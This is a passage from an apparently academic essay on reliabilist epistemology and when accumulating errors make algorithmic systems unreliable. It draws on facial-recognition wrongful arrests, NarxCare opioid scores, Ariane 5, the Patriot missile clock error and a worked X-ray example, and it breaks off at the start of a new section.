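In 2021 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the Detroit police on behalf of Robert Williams, whom they had wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. Supporters of the technology called the arrest an isolated mistake. The ACLU replies in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial recognition technology* that such arrests have continued. These arrests do not establish an error rate without the number of searches the police ran. But the ACLU also gives a reason to expect more of them. The software looks for similar faces,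 so its false matches tend to resemble the suspect, and a witness or detective who compares the two faces may repeat the software's mistake.

NarxCare, another of Durán's examples, is American software that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) describes the case of Kathryn, a Michigan student with endometriosis, a painful condition of the womb lining. In July 2020 a hospital stopped her opioids because of her scores and sent her home still in severe pain. Two weeks later her gynaecologist dropped her as a patient, citing NarxCare. Kathryn eventually found a likely explanation. Her two sick dogs were on opioids and sedatives, and vets' prescriptions go under the owner's name, so she seemed to be getting drugs from many doctors.

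Durán says the system was surely reliable for all other cases, and the company behind it told WIRED that pets' prescriptions very rarely raise a score. But these prescriptions are only one possible source of error. WIRED cites a study in which 20% of the patients most likely to be flagged as "doctor-shoppers" had cancer, which often requires seeing several specialists.

Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring and the need for transparent AI regulation*, rebuilt the model behind NarxCare's overdose score from the company's published description and tested versions of it on California prescription records and on insurance claims. The versions' precision, the share of flagged patients who really had the predicted outcome, ranged from 0.01 to 0.32, whereas the company had reported 0.75. The test was indirect, because NarxCare's model was trained on overdose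 deaths, while the rebuilt versions predicted addiction treatment or other opioid-related harms, which changes the precision one should expect. The company may also use unpublished steps. But even a precision of 0.75 means that one flag in four is wrong, so Kathryn's score may have been an unusual example of a fairly common kind of error.

These cases support Humphreys less than they first appear to, because the errors may not have been rare for the relevant task. They do not refute him, since a system could still make a grave error that is rare for its task. Durán intends the reply to cover that possibility too.

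### Bad luck and the rerun test

Durán asks how the error affects the reasons people had for calling the system reliable. He first distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. A random error comes from a faulty run that is unpredictable and hard to reproduce, such as one in which two parts of a program happen to finish in the wrong order. Durán calls a grave random error epistemic bad luck and thinks people can still regard the system as reliable. A systematic error comes from a lasting flaw in the program, its data or its assumptions.

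Durán proposes running the algorithm at least twice under similar conditions to tell whether a grave error is systematic or just bad luck. If independent runs produce the same error, bad luck is very unlikely and the error is probably systematic.

The test helps find a fault, but it does not show how common the fault is. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so it will repeat an error on every rerun, even if that input comes up only once in a million uses. Kathryn's prescription record would have produced the same score however many times her doctor requested it. Someone would have had to check other patients' records to find out how many of them were affected.

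An error that disappears on a rerun may also be common. If a random fault spoils 1% of the hospital's readings, a second reading of the same X-ray will be free of the fault 99% of the time, but the fault will still spoil about ten readings a week.

Even random faults make a system less reliable. If they make it wrong in one run out of 1,000, its propensity to be right is lower than that of an otherwise identical system without them. Durán seems to accept this in a footnote, where he agrees with a reviewer that any error implies some degree of unreliability. Since his theory already tolerates infrequent ordinary errors, it would be more consistent to treat grave random errors the same way, as lowering the system's reliability, though often too little to take it below the threshold.

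The same reviewer objected that a rerun is not always possible or sensible, and gave Ariane 5 as an example. That rocket could not fly again, but the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board could rerun its software on the ground. The flight had also included something like a rerun, because the backup navigation unit, which had the same hardware and software as the active one, failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. Durán's test correctly classifies the error as systematic, but the diagnosis came too late to save the rocket.

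The Board also found that the designers had prepared mainly for random hardware faults. They had programmed each unit to shut down after any software exception, assuming that such a fault had occurred and that the backup would take over. This is sensible if one unit breaks by chance, but it fails when both units run the same flawed program. The Board recommended assuming that software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct. Durán's test does not settle what to assume before anyone has managed a rerun, but after a grave error the Board's assumption is safer.

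### Suspending the verdict, replacing the indicator and asking others

Durán traces systematic errors to a reliability indicator that was inadequate, incorrect or missing, each of which calls for a different response. An inadequate indicator supports reliability only under limited conditions, an incorrect one is the wrong kind of evidence for the task, and a missing one is a check nobody made.

Durán's example of an inadequate indicator is face recognition during the COVID-19 pandemic, when an algorithm that had worked well on uncovered faces was used on people in surgical masks. Durán calls an indicator "conditionally reliable" if it supports reliability in a new setting only when its methods and standards are reliable there too. Goldman uses the phrase differently, to relate true inputs to true outputs. When the conditions no longer hold, people should suspend their verdict instead of revoking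 it. They can reinstate it when the masks come off or when developers have adapted the algorithm to them. Durán compares this to seeing a barn, which people do reliably on a clear day but perhaps not in fog.

Suspending and revoking a verdict have the same immediate effect, because nobody should rely on the masked matches in either case. After a suspension, people can rely on the system again once the old conditions return, whereas after a revocation they need new evidence that it works. Suspension can also apply to only some outputs, so the hospital could stop relying on its system for children and continue to use it for adults.

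Suspending the verdict would also suit the suspected defect in the Bayesian illustration. The hospital could keep the system running while radiologists checked every reading. If five more weeks passed without a grave error, the probability of the defect would fall from 95% to about 12%. However, someone has to notice a reason to do so. Masks are easy to see, but the Ariane engineers did not realise that a faster rocket would take one of their variables out of range.

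To deal with incorrect indicators, Durán proposes an "anti-defeat clause", which lets a person keep relying on an indicator unless a better one is available to them that would lead them to give up their belief. The clause resembles Goldman's no-defeater clause, but applies to indicators instead of processes. For Wu and Zhang's face-reading network, the better indicator would exclude facial traits and require measures drawn from theories of crime. Anyone who had it available would be obliged to adopt it, unless another indicator defeated it.

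Durán seems too lenient in not requiring people to revise past beliefs that rested on the old indicator. If a forensic laboratory learns that its method never identified suspects properly, it has as much reason to reopen last year's cases as to change how it handles new ones.

It is also unclear when a better indicator counts as available. The Ariane engineers could have fed simulated flight signals into the navigation unit on the ground but did not, and the Board concluded that this test would have exposed the fault. The project team also left the real units out of its full-system simulations, partly because it considered them already fully qualified. If a test counts as available whenever people could run it, the engineers' confidence was unjustified before the launch, but if it counts only once they have run it, people could keep their confidence justified by testing less.

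Durán classifies Ariane 5 as an incorrect indicator, but the other labels fit it too. The Ariane 4 record was inadequate for a rocket with a different trajectory, and a test on the new trajectory was missing. Durán prescribes a different response for each label, so the classification is more useful as a list of things to investigate after an error than as a rule for deciding what to do next.

Missing indicators are the hardest to deal with, because people often do not know that anything is missing. Durán proposes "supercharging" social scrutiny, so that the relevant community examines critical outputs and can override an earlier verdict about the system. He does not want people to check every output, because that would defeat the purpose of using an algorithm. But a doctor who had compared Kathryn's flagged prescriptions with her medical history might have discovered that they were for her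 dogs.

Social scrutiny works only if people are free to disagree with the system and have the relevant facts. WIRED reports that most states require doctors to consult the prescription databases before prescribing controlled drugs, and that doctors can face prosecution for prescribing to patients deemed high risk. Doctors therefore have a strong motive to go along with a high risk score.

In a similar case, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), police used a false face-recognition match to obtain a warrant for Robert Dillon for a crime in a city he had never been to. The ACLU of Florida, which represents him, alleges that the police did not mention in their application that the suspect was a regular at a restaurant five hours from Dillon's home, or that a search of number-plate records had not placed Dillon's car anywhere near it. If this is right,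 a person reviewed the application but lacked the evidence needed to make that check effective.

### Weighing errors by their cost

Durán's conditions mostly concern what an error reveals. The harm it does can be included more directly, by giving each kind of error a cost and multiplying the cost by how often the error occurs. The sum of these products is the expected cost per use. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that one system makes errors in 1% of its uses and each costs 1 unit, while another makes errors in 0.1% of its uses and each costs 100 units. Their expected costs per use are:

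- 0.01 × 1 = 0.01
- 0.001 × 100 = 0.1

The system with a truth ratio of 99.9% therefore does ten times as much harm per use as the one with a truth ratio of 99%. This supports Humphreys's claim that frequency alone is not enough, at least for deciding which system to use.

The same can happen at the hospital. In a week with 1,000 X-rays and 100 fractures, its system raises 45 false alarms and misses 5 fractures, so it is right on 950 X-rays. If a missed fracture does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the week's errors do 45 + (5 × 20) = 145 units of harm. A more cautious system might raise 90 false alarms and miss only one fracture, which would do 110 units of harm. The hospital would have good reason to prefer that system, even though it would be right on only 909 X-rays.

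Durán worries that ceasing to call an algorithm reliable after a single grave error could do more harm than good, since every algorithm will make some grave errors. Whether he is right depends on what would replace the algorithm. If the system misses one broken neck a year and the radiologists who would replace it would miss two, abandoning the system after its first such error would harm patients, other things being equal. If the radiologists would miss none, the same error might be reason enough to switch.

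But calculating expected cost requires putting very different harms on one scale. A hospital may reasonably refuse to treat a death as equal to some large number of unnecessary plaster casts, or may set one rule for overall accuracy and a stricter one for the worst errors, such as missed neck fractures. Like overall accuracy, expected cost can also hide harm that falls mostly on one group.

### Stakes, belief and action

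The cost of an error may affect whether a belief is justified, or only what people should do about it. Schmidt and Blatt, who want the reliability threshold to rise with the moral stakes, draw on pragmatic encroachment, the view that practical stakes can affect whether a belief is justified or counts as knowledge. In a standard example they use, you pass your bank on a Friday, see a long queue and decide to come back the next day, because you remember that the bank opens on Saturdays. If missing the deposit would mean a small fine, you seem to know that the bank will be open. If missing it would be disastrous, you seem not to know until you have checked, although your memory is just as good.

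Philosophers who reject this view hold that your belief is equally justified in both cases, but that you need more certainty before you act on it when the stakes are high. A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that acting on a correct output gains *g*, acting on a wrong one loses *l*, and the output is right with probability *p*. Acting is better on average than doing nothing if *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*l*, which means that

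*p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*).

If a wrong output does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, *p*, the probability that the output is right, must be above 90% for acting on it to do more good than harm on average. If it does 99 times as much harm, *p* must be above 99%. The threshold for action therefore rises with the stakes, but the calculation does not require the threshold for justified belief to rise too.

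The hospital could use the same rule under either view, but the views differ on whether its doctors' beliefs are justified. Suppose two patients have equally clear X-rays and the same reading of "fracture", but one will get a splint and the other a risky operation. If stakes affect justification, a doctor could be justified in believing the first reading but not the second, although the system and the evidence are equally good. If they don't, both beliefs are equally justified, but the surgeon should still get a second opinion before operating. The second view seems better, because a patient's treatment plan has no bearing on whether the bone is broken. Even on this view, though, Humphreys is right that a justified belief may not be good enough to act on.

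Schmidt and Blatt also say that people relying on a system need better reasons when the stakes are high, and may need separate thresholds for different errors and social groups. The radiation map their rescue robot makes is designed to detect radiation from solid objects, and gamma rays can hide alpha or beta radiation. An officer who does not know this could assume a blank area is safe and walk into a contaminated room. The threshold for "no radiation here" therefore has to be especially high, and it applies to the officer's interpretation as well as the map. Most users cannot assess this themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to check both the system and its users' training.

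Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, go further in separating belief from use. They accept that reliability can justify believing an opaque model's output, but argue that using the output to make serious decisions about people also needs moral justification. For that, those affected must be able to challenge the decision, and someone must be accountable for it. One of their examples is COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. A prisoner cannot explain extenuating circumstances to the model, and its statistics about a large group do not show why this person would commit another crime. Smart and colleagues therefore want such models to have a "moral wrapper" of human procedures that lets people contest the results.

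Their conclusion that moral knowledge cannot have a reliabilist justification may be too strong. Appeals correct some errors, so a process that includes them can have a higher truth ratio than the model alone, and a reliabilist can value them for that reason. But an appeal also provides an answer, which a person facing a longer sentence is owed even if the procedure seldom changes the result. When WIRED published Kathryn's story in August 2021, she was still trying to clear her record and patients had no clear way to seek redress, a problem that better accuracy for other patients would not have solved for her.

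## Whether accrued errors make up, reveal or cause unreliability

When Ferrario and colleagues write that accruing errors eventually make a process unreliable, they could mean any of three things. Errors can make up unreliability, as lost matches make up a team's losing record. They can reveal it, as symptoms reveal an illness that is already there. Or they can cause it, as a nervous speaker's first stumble can lead to more.

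If reliability is a truth ratio, which philosophers also call a frequency, errors partly make up unreliability. If the hospital's system misreads 101 of its 1,000 X-rays in a week, its truth ratio for that week is 89.9%. That is just below the hospital's threshold, so the system is unreliable that week even if nothing else goes wrong.

If reliability is a propensity, errors are only evidence about it. A fair coin that lands tails ten times in a row is still fair. But someone who didn't know whether the coin was fair would have reason to suspect it, because a fair coin has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of landing tails ten times in a row. Similarly, an X-ray system with a 95% propensity to read each X-ray correctly, and whose errors are independent, will misread between about 36 and 64 X-rays in most weeks. A week with 101 errors is strong evidence that the system's propensity is no longer 95%,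 or never was, but those errors didn't lower it.

Errors lower a propensity only if they affect the process or its later inputs, for example if the hospital retrains the system on its own uncorrected readings. Otherwise, the wrong readings stay in the patients' files, and the model is unchanged when it reads the next X-ray.

When doctors should have stopped believing the system depends on which of these relations holds. Suppose errors become much more common in week 51. If they reveal that the propensity was below 90% all along, perhaps because the test images at launch were too easy, the doctors' beliefs were never justified, even before anyone suspected a problem. If a new scanner lowered the propensity in week 51, their earlier beliefs were justified. If earlier errors caused the decline, their beliefs were justified until the propensity fell below 90%, and the hospital could have prevented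 the decline by correcting those errors in time.

### The claim about propensity

Ferrario and colleagues write that the accrual of errors "would affect the propensity of the process" to give adequate predictions. Read literally, this is a causal claim, and it is false for any system whose errors don't feed back into it. However, although they describe reliability as dispositional, which suggests a propensity, they add that computational reliabilism is compatible with either a propensity or a frequency interpretation.

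Durán had already sided with propensity over Goldman's "frequentist" reliabilism in *Beyond transparency*. He follows Alston (1995), who argues in *How to Think about Reliability* that reliability is a propensity rather than a track record. A new thermometer can be perfectly reliable before anyone uses it, and an atlas can be reliable even if nobody ever opens it. Alston compares reliability to elasticity, which a rubber band has even if no one stretches it.

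This view makes it hard to take literally Durán's own remark that the propensity shifts if failures persist. If a system with a propensity of 95% keeps failing 5% of the time for years, its propensity has not shifted. If it starts failing 15% of the time, something other than the failures has presumably changed, and the failures are evidence of that change.

Both remarks are easier to defend as claims about evidence. Elsewhere in their paper, Ferrario and colleagues already treat a record of people and AI systems predicting better together than apart as "evidential rather than constitutive", meaning that the record supports the conclusion that the process is reliable, but reliability does not consist in having such a record. They could treat a record of errors the same way.

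Whether errors show that a propensity has declined may also depend on what has the propensity. In *A Reliabilism without Counterexamples and Reference Class Problems*, Ask Zaar (2025) distinguishes a cognitive process's disposition to produce true beliefs from the circumstances of its use. Rain can stop a match from lighting without removing its disposition to light when struck. In the same way, bad circumstances can mask a good process's disposition to produce true beliefs. Ask Zaar holds that beliefs from such a process are still justified, though they don't amount to knowledge.

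If a faulty scanner blurred every image, the hospital's model would still be disposed to read clear X-rays correctly, and by this reasoning its readings might still justify belief while errors accumulated. But the hospital needs to know the propensity of the whole arrangement, including the scanner and the patients who actually come in. Ferrario and colleagues seem to take a similar view, since they define reliability over the kinds of cases in which people use a process.

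### Which outputs count at a given time

If reliability is a truth ratio, someone has to decide which outputs count towards it. Frise calls this the temporality problem and sets out five possible answers. The table applies them to a system that is right on 95% of X-rays for 50 weeks and on 70% for the next 50, after which the hospital withdraws it. The hospital calculates the ratio at the end of each week. Where an answer doesn't specify a date or period, the table uses an illustrative one.

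| Account | A process is reliable if its truth ratio is high enough for | Verdict on the X-ray system |
|---|---|---|
| Enduring | all outputs to date, at every point in its history | Never reliable, because the ratio drops below 90% in week 63 |
| Opportune | all outputs up to one special time, here its withdrawal | Never reliable, at 82.5% |
| Period | outputs between two fixed dates, here weeks 11 to 52 | Always reliable, at 94% |
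| Historical | all outputs up to now | Reliable until week 62, unreliable from week 63 |
| Proximate | outputs near the present, here the latest four weeks | Reliable until week 50, unreliable from week 51 |

On the Enduring, Opportune and Period accounts, a process is either always reliable or never reliable, so it cannot become unreliable. On the Enduring account, for example, the errors up to week 63 would mean that doctors were not justified in believing the system even in week 1. Ferrario and colleagues say that errors ultimately make a process unreliable. This can be true only on an account that allows reliability to change, such as the Historical or Proximate account.

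The Historical ratio reacts slowly because good weeks build up a reserve. A week at 95% accuracy gives 950 correct readings, 50 more than the hospital requires, so the reserve after 50 such weeks is 2,500. A week at 70% falls 200 short. Twelve bad weeks use up 2,400 of the reserve and leave the ratio at 90.2%, and the thirteenth lowers it to 89.8%. By then the system has misread 3,900 X-rays since the decline began. The four-week ratio is already down to 88.75% after the first bad week.

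In general, if a system's accuracy is *a* for *N* weeks and then falls to *b*, its cumulative ratio stays at or above a threshold *r* for

*N*(*a* − *r*) / (*r* − *b*)

further weeks. Here that is 50 × 0.05 / 0.20, or 12.5. If the system had worked well for 100 weeks instead of 50, the same collapse would take 25 weeks to use up the reserve. The longer a system has performed well, the longer its cumulative record hides a decline.

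The record is also slow to recover. If engineers restored the system to 95% after 20 bad weeks, the cumulative ratio would take another 30 weeks to return to 90%, although the four-week ratio would recover in four weeks. The Historical account is therefore a poor guide to whether a doctor should believe today's reading.

The Proximate account does better, but it doesn't specify how close to the present an output must be to count. On Frise's wording, outputs shortly after the present can count as well as those shortly before it. If the window covered two weeks on either side, the system would already be unreliable at the end of week 50, at 82.5%, because of errors it had not yet made. A window covering only past outputs avoids this but is slow to reflect smaller declines. If accuracy fell to 88% instead of 70%, the four-week ratio would not drop below 90% until the third bad week.

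Frise also objects that these accounts would let people learn about the world in illegitimate ways. If most people in the future lived in machines that fed them false experiences, perception would be mostly wrong over the whole of history. So if reliability depends on that whole history, and people are justified in believing what they see today, no such future will happen. But nobody can find that out by thinking about justification.

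This objection has less force against the hospital's use of a recent window. The doctors think today's readings are justified because they have seen the system's record, so it isn't suspicious for them to infer from the readings being justified that the record is good. Inferring that the system will still be working well next year would be a problem.

### When one more error tips the balance

With any exact threshold, a single error can decide whether a system counts as reliable. Suppose the system has read 999 X-rays in a week and got 899 of them right. If the next reading is right, its truth ratio is 90% and it meets the threshold. If the next reading is wrong, its ratio is 89.9% and it misses the threshold, so none of the week's readings justifies belief. This is a problem because the truth of one belief should not decide whether a thousand others are justified. Frise calls it the difference-maker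 problem.

A doctor is justified in believing the last reading if and only if it is correct. Reliabilists set the threshold below 100% so that a false belief could be justified, but a false belief in this reading cannot be.

Frise's instability problem arises when reliability can change over time. A process near the threshold might switch between reliable and unreliable from week to week without its users being able to notice. For example, if the system had a steady propensity of 91% and independent errors, its weekly truth ratio would fall below 90% by chance about one week in eight. If the weekly ratio decided whether beliefs were justified, doctors would keep losing and regaining justification while the system stayed the same.

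One response is to say that a belief stays as justified as it was when someone formed it. This is sensible in the hospital, since a scanner fault in March gives no reason to doubt a reading from January. But it only helps with old beliefs. Frise imagines Maria, who watches a sunset and keeps forming the belief that the sun is still setting. If her process keeps switching between reliable and unreliable, her beliefs will alternate between justified and unjustified, although nothing relevant has changed for her.

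The problem also remains if the threshold is vague, as Goldman made it. Frise points out that one error could still move a process from clearly reliable to borderline, and one more correct output could move it back.

Defining reliability as a propensity seems to avoid the problem better, because one wrong reading does not change what the system is disposed to do. Frise replies that many philosophers define propensity as a truth ratio across a range of possible worlds, and that one belief in one of those worlds could still determine whether the ratio is high enough for reliability. This is true if the range contains a limited number of cases that all count equally, but not if a propensity is a probability over indefinitely many possible cases, because no single case then has enough weight to make that difference.

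### Whether anyone can test a propensity

Some reliabilists treat a propensity as primitive, meaning that it is not made up of any pattern of actual or possible outputs. Frise accepts that this avoids the temporality problem but objects that nobody could then find out which processes are reliable. If people use track records as a guide, they again have to decide which period's outputs are relevant. If they use their intuitions about which beliefs are justified, they can no longer test reliabilism against those intuitions, because they have already relied on the intuitions to decide which processes are reliable.

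The point about intuitions is a serious difficulty for philosophers who want evidence that reliabilism is true, but the point about track records matters less to a hospital. Although Alston denies that reliability is a frequency, he still thinks that counting right and wrong results is the most direct way to assess it. The count must include enough cases, and the more the cases vary, the more it needs. The cases must also be varied enough to rule out other explanations of the results, just as an arithmetic test should include both easy and hard sums. Results from 1,000 obvious fractures would be little evidence of the system's propensity on ordinary X-rays.

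Choosing a period is also less of a problem if the errors are only evidence of unreliability. On a frequency view, either the four-week ratio of 88.75% or the cumulative ratio of nearly 95% in week 51 could count as the system's reliability. On a propensity view, both ratios are evidence of the system's propensity to predict correctly, and the hospital can use the recent one to look for a change and the longer one to judge how the system usually performs. A badly chosen period can mislead the hospital, but it doesn't change how reliable the system is.

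Frise further objects that a propensity fixed by logic alone would be the same in every environment. It could not decline when a scanner broke or the patients changed, so it could not explain how a working system becomes unreliable. The hospital needs to measure a propensity that depends on its actual circumstances.

Tolly, in *Does reliabilism have a temporality problem?*, denies that Frise has found a new reason to reject reliabilism. According to Tolly, principled time limits defeat Frise's argument wherever its premises are plausible. Some versions of the argument leave reliabilists without a clear answer, but Tolly thinks these rely on controversial premises that at best lack motivation and at worst reopen older disputes. Frise concedes that the experience machine resembles an older example, in which a demon deceives someone whose beliefs still seem justified, but considers it a new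 problem because it concerns the actual world. Even if Tolly is right, the hospital cannot use a general defence of reliabilism to decide whether to look at four weeks or forty.

### Where a process begins

A process's starting point can also be unclear. Weatherson (2012), in *The Temporal Generality Problem*, points out that one event can end several overlapping processes. Someone who travels from Michigan to a friend's apartment in New York finishes the whole journey and the walk from the subway with the same last step. They may be good at finding their way through Manhattan on foot but bad at getting to the airport on time, so the walk may be reliable even if the whole journey isn't.

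A doctor's belief about an X-ray has the same structure. Suppose 12% of the hospital's images are blurred, and the system is right on 95% of the clear images and half of the blurred ones. A process that starts with a clear image is right 95% of the time, while one that starts when the patient walks into the X-ray room is right 89.6% of the time, just below the hospital's threshold. A doctor who believes a reading of a clear image has used both processes, and reliabilists need to explain which one decides whether the belief is justified.

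Sometimes it is easy to tell how a process should be described. Weatherson imagines someone who hears an astrologer predict that Napoleon will win the 2013 US presidential election and deduces that there will be an election in 2013. The deduction is valid, but it is better to describe it as deduction from an unreliable source, which is an unreliable process.

Weatherson thinks the problem is much harder in cases of bootstrapping, where someone uses a device's own outputs to show that the device is accurate. Suppose the screen shows "fracture". The doctor sees this, believes there is a fracture, and concludes that the system got this one right. Each step seems reliable if the system is, but the whole procedure is clearly a bad way to check it. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith therefore judges the procedure unreliable. Weatherson agrees, but notes that the doctor's conclusion then comes from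 both a reliable final step and an unreliable longer process, so reliabilism seems to make it both justified and unjustified.

If a hospital used an X-ray system's own readings as the right answers, it would never record an error, however many X-rays the system misread. A low error count is evidence of reliability only if the right answers come from a source other than the system.

### Which cases are similar enough

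A system can also accumulate errors on cases that have little to do with the one at hand. In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, Buijsman (2023) argues that reliabilists should measure a process over inputs similar to the present one rather than over everything it could receive. Almost no image classifier would be reliable over all possible inputs. In one experiment Buijsman describes, a model recognised vehicles perfectly in ordinary positions but misclassified 97% of their possible poses. It classified a motor scooter doing a wheelie as a parachute and an overturned fire truck as a bobsled. Buijsman still thinks people can form justified beliefs from such systems when they use them on the ordinary inputs that the systems handle well.

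The same reasoning applies to groups of people. Buijsman cites a study of systems that classified people's gender from photographs, in which accuracy was around 99% for white men but as low as 65.3% for the worst-served group. Buijsman would judge each output by the system's accuracy on similar faces. The output for a white man could therefore be justified despite errors on other faces, but the output for a person in the worst-served group would not be, because the system makes too many errors on faces like theirs.

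This resembles assigning a child's X-ray to a narrower process type, as the hospital might after learning that its system is right on only 86% of children. But Buijsman keeps the type broad and measures its reliability over a narrower set of cases. Most accounts distinguish process types by how the believer thinks, and if a doctor simply believes the screen, her thinking is the same for a child as for an adult. Letting every factor that affects accuracy define a new type would be worse, because the types would shrink until each contained only right answers or only wrong ones.

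Buijsman also restricts the measurement to similar contents, meaning cases where the system gives the same answer or should have given it. In a week with 1,000 X-rays, 100 fractures, 45 false alarms and 5 missed fractures, the system reports or should report a fracture on 145 X-rays, and it is right on 95 of them, or 66%. For "no fracture", it is right on 855 out of 905, or 94%. A doctor could therefore be justified in believing the system's "no fracture" reports but not its "fracture" reports.

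The difficulty is to decide what counts as similar. One measure Buijsman mentions adds up the differences between two inputs, after dividing each by how much that variable usually varies:

distance = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / *m*ₖ

Here *x*ₖ and *x*′ₖ are the two inputs' values for variable *k*, and *m*ₖ is the median distance of that variable's values from their median. If *m*ₖ for age is 12 years, patients aged 40 and 52 are one unit apart on age, and so are patients aged 8 and 20. But only the second pair includes a child, whose bones are still growing. A useful measure for X-rays would need medical knowledge that the formula does not contain.

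The range must not be too narrow either. Buijsman discusses someone who multiplies numbers by adding them, which gives the right answer for 2 × 2. If the method is tested only on that problem, it is always right. Buijsman therefore wants a reasonably large range, chosen without looking at where the process succeeds, and also requires that its success there not be accidental. Buijsman leaves the definition of an accident for later work.

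Durán similarly accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. His example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for recommending cancer treatments. He considers it a success in the United States, though he notes reports that many claims about it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnosis. A good record in one country was clearly not enough to justify believing the system's outputs in another, even though disagreement with doctors does not prove those outputs wrong.

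Narrowing both the period and the range leaves fewer cases to count. If only 20 recent X-rays are similar to a particular child's wrist X-ray, each one accounts for five percentage points of the system's accuracy. The system passes with 18 right and fails with 17, which makes Frise's difference-maker problem worse.

### Whether degrees soften the jumps

An obvious remedy is to treat justification as a matter of degree. Alston points out that reliability comes in degrees, and that calling something simply "reliable" assumes some minimum. If a doctor's belief is justified to the degree that the system is reliable, one more error in a thousand readings lowers that degree by only a tenth of a percentage point. When the system's reliability wavers around 90%, the belief then becomes slightly more or less justified, instead of gaining and losing its justification entirely.

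Ferrario and colleagues could adopt this remedy, since they also say that reliability comes in degrees. However, their definition of computational reliabilism makes justification all or nothing, which requires a cut-off somewhere. They would have to replace that definition with one that lets justification come in degrees too.

Treating justification as a matter of degree still leaves an oddity. If reliability is the proportion of readings that are true, including the present one, then the belief in the present reading is slightly more justified if that reading is true. The effect is negligible among 1,000 readings but not among 20. Treating reliability as a propensity avoids this, because the proportion of true readings is then only an estimate of reliability.

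Treating reliability as a matter of degree also doesn't settle which outputs count. After 13 bad weeks, the X-ray system has a truth ratio of 89.8% over its whole history but 70% over the latest four weeks, so a doctor deciding how far to believe today's reading gets two very different answers. Buijsman describes an account by the philosopher Martin Jönsson on which a belief's degree of justification depends on how reliable the process is, as estimated by the person judging the belief. Two managers who looked at different periods could then correctly attribute different degrees of justification to the same doctor, so the account describes their disagreement but doesn't settle it.

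A single degree of reliability may also be too simple. Palermos argues in *Dimensional Reliabilism* that reliability has several dimensions, although epistemologists have implicitly treated it as having only one. In the hospital, the reliability figure a doctor should use depends at least on the period, the kind of patient and the answer on the screen.

The hospital still needs a cut-off for action, because it has to either keep using the system or stop. If the rule is to pause the system whenever the four-week ratio drops below 90%, the decision will sometimes depend on a single reading, just as one mile an hour can decide whether a driver is speeding. This is acceptable in a rule meant to make people act at a definite point. But the reading that triggers the pause should hardly change how strongly a doctor believes the other readings.

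## How errors grow within a single run

An AI system that reads each X-ray separately can misread one patient's wrist without affecting its reading of the next patient's ankle. But when one step's output becomes the next step's input, an early error can make later results wrong even if the later steps are carried out perfectly. This growth of error along a chain is called compounding.

Such a step can still be conditionally reliable in Goldman's sense, meaning that its outputs tend to be true if its inputs are. Someone who adds up a bill correctly but copies one price wrongly gets a wrong total. For Goldman, justification therefore depends on a belief's history. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he requires that history to go back to reliable processes that don't start from beliefs, such as perception.

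Goldman's principle that such steps pass on the justification of their inputs does not limit the number of steps. Suppose the hospital adds software that takes each reading, measures the break, classifies it, drafts a report and so on. The reading is right 95% of the time, and each later step is right 99% of the time if everything before it was right. After five added steps, the chance that everything is right is 0.95 × 0.99⁵, or 90.3%. After six, it is 89.4%, which is below the hospital's threshold. Yet every step is conditionally reliable and starts from a justified belief, so the principle implies that the final belief is justified. Conjunctions of separate readings raise the same difficulty, but a chain raises it even for someone who believes only the final output. A reliabilist would do better to assess the whole chain and treat a chain of five steps and a chain of 50 as different process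 types.

### Values that are slightly off

Many steps produce a number that is slightly too high or too low, as can happen when someone measures a long corridor by laying a one-metre stick end to end 100 times. How fast the total error grows depends on how the errors at different steps are related.

If each placement is off by about 1 mm, independently and as often too far as too short, the errors partly cancel. The variances of independent errors add, so after *n* steps with a typical error of σ each, the total error has variance *n*σ² and a typical size of σ√*n*. For the corridor, the total error is typically about 10 mm.

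If the stick itself is 1 mm too short, the errors don't cancel. A constant bias *b* adds up to *nb*, which is 100 mm here. With both kinds of error, the typical total is √(*n*σ² + *n*²*b*²). The bias term grows faster, so in a long enough run even a tiny bias adds more to the total than the random errors do.

In an unstable system, each step enlarges the existing error. If every step multiplies the error by λ, a starting error *e* becomes λⁿ*e* after *n* steps. With λ = 1.1, an error of 1 mm becomes almost 14 metres after 100 steps. Weather forecasts have a limited range partly because small errors in the measured state of the atmosphere grow until the forecast is useless.

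If a process adds a new error *b* at each step and keeps a fraction λ of the old error, with λ below 1, the total error never exceeds *b*/(1 − λ). With *b* = 1 mm and λ = 0.9, the total stays below 10 mm however long the process runs, so a long run can still be reliable even though every step adds an error.

The failure of a Patriot air-defence battery in the 1991 Gulf War is a well-documented case of constant bias. On 25 February, the battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, attributes the failure to a small error in how the system's computer calculated time.

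The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To predict where a missile would appear next, the computer had to convert that count into a real number, but its 24-bit registers could not hold the result exactly. The calculated time therefore fell about 0.000000095 seconds further behind with each tick. After the battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the total error was 0.3433 seconds, and the radar searched for the Scud about 687 metres from where it should have.

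If the errors had been the same size but random and independent, they would typically have added up to about 0.00018 seconds, because the square root of 3.6 million is about 1,900. The radar would have been off by about 36 centimetres.

Two weeks before the attack, the Army had received Israeli data showing that the search area had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The shift was proportional to running time, and the system could not track a Scud after a shift of 50%, so the limit was about 20 hours of running. But officials assumed that nobody ran the system for that long, and GAO found that they had not used the data to calculate the limit. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant. Corrected software arrived in Dhahran the day after the attack.

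Accumulating errors made the Patriot less likely to track a Scud the longer it ran, although the error from any single clock tick was negligible and no part broke. Its designers had expected it to run for only a few hours. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reversed the decline by setting the clock back to zero.

### Steps that are right or wrong

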